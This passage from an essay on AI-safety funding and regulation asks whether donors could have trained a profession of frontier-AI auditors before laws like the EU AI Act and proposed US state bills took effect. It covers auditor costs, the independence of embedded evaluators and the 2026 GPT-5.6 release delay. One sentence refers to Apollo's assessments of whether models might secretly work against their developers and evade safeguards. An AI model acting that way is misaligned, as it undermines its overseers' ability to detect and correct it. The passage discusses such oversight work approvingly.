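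If a training place costs $100,000, the training money would pay for 20 people to qualify each year, for a total of 140 by the end of 2026. The early groups would have learned to audit for bias, because few tests for dangerous capabilities existed before 2023. They would have needed retraining later, but they could have audited hiring tools in the meantime.

Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly compliance audit of each developer and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months, which makes four jobs a year per developer. Apollo's current assessment inside OpenAI takes six people four months, so one team could do three jobs a year. Five developers would need 20 jobs a year, or seven teams totaling 42 people. A law that strict could have started in 2026 if 30% of the trainees were still auditing.

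That is probably too optimistic. Apollo's assessment covers only whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. With teams of 12, complying with the law would take 84 people, or 60% of the trainees.

Retaining the auditors would also have cost far more than training them. At $300,000 a year each, well below the top of METR's pay scale, 42 auditors would cost $12.6 million a year, nearly as much as all seven years of training. Companies had no legal duty to buy frontier audits during those years, so donors would have had to pay most of the salaries. A grant for training alone might mainly have trained people whom the companies then hired.

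| Part of the system | What donors could have paid for by 2026 | What would still have needed a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Paid editors, common definitions, a voluntary confidential channel | A duty to search logs and report; power to demand records |
| Auditors | Trained people, a syllabus, a professional code | A duty on every developer to admit them; licences that a public body can withdraw |
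| Access | Secure rooms and better testing tools | A right to enter when a company refuses |
| Results | Published reports | An order to fix a fault or delay a release |

In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions outside investigators should answer after an incident and the access they might need. Donors could have paid for such an outline years earlier, but they could not have compelled a company to answer the questions.

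The most likely legal effect of having a hundred trained auditors would have been on timing. Supporters of the Illinois law could have pointed to them when asking for its audits to start before 2028, and opponents would have lost one of their better arguments. The auditors would have been much less likely to change the minds of officials who opposed regulation altogether.

### The European Union

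The EU regulated AI without waiting for donors to build an auditing profession. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators adopted it in 2024, and the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, called the EU "furthest ahead" and described the office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI. Foundations supported some of the civil society groups that took part in the debate, but public institutions created the law and the office.

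This is good evidence that a government can create legal powers without the infrastructure that safety donors supposedly neglected, but weaker evidence about whether those powers will work. The AI Office will have to draw its outside experts from the same small pool as everyone else, and the rules on general-purpose models have been enforceable for only a few months, too short a time to judge.

Public institutions also faced lobbying. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in effect. They also note that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital policy, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, the French AI company. European regulators have broader powers than American ones in many fields, so donors can't account for the difference between them.

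### Whether people have to come before the law

Defenders of the donor-neglect argument can reasonably reply that a law can only use organisations and people that already exist. A legislature can order audits quickly, but if nobody competent can do them, companies will buy poor ones. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that demanding more than auditors can supply encourages them to cut corners.

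The events of mid-2026 support the reply. In June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved customers one at a time. Hashim points out that the government had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. The delay was reportedly meant in part to give officials time to finish a testing framework. The White House had resisted regulation, and now it wanted to act but lacked the means. A standard that donors had paid for in 2022 could have been useful that month, even without a statute.

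Some legislators seem to accept the point. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were writing a bill with licensed verifiers and a period for building up their numbers, when the government would do some of the work. This weakens part of the defenders' reply, because a law can fund the preparation it needs. But the plan depends on the government having staff to lend, and the small federal testing center has barely any.

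Demand can also create supply quickly. Weeks after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, it named the consulting firm Accenture as the first, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Commercial firms can therefore fill the posts without donors, and donor money seems more useful for auditors who don't depend on the companies.

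Safety donors paid for independent evaluators before any frontier audit law existed, and METR is the clearest case. But METR did not set out to be an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its top priority was the science of evaluations and that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It hoped that governments, companies or other third parties would use its methods. To have a profession of auditors ready by 2026, donors would also have had to fund training and professional standards.
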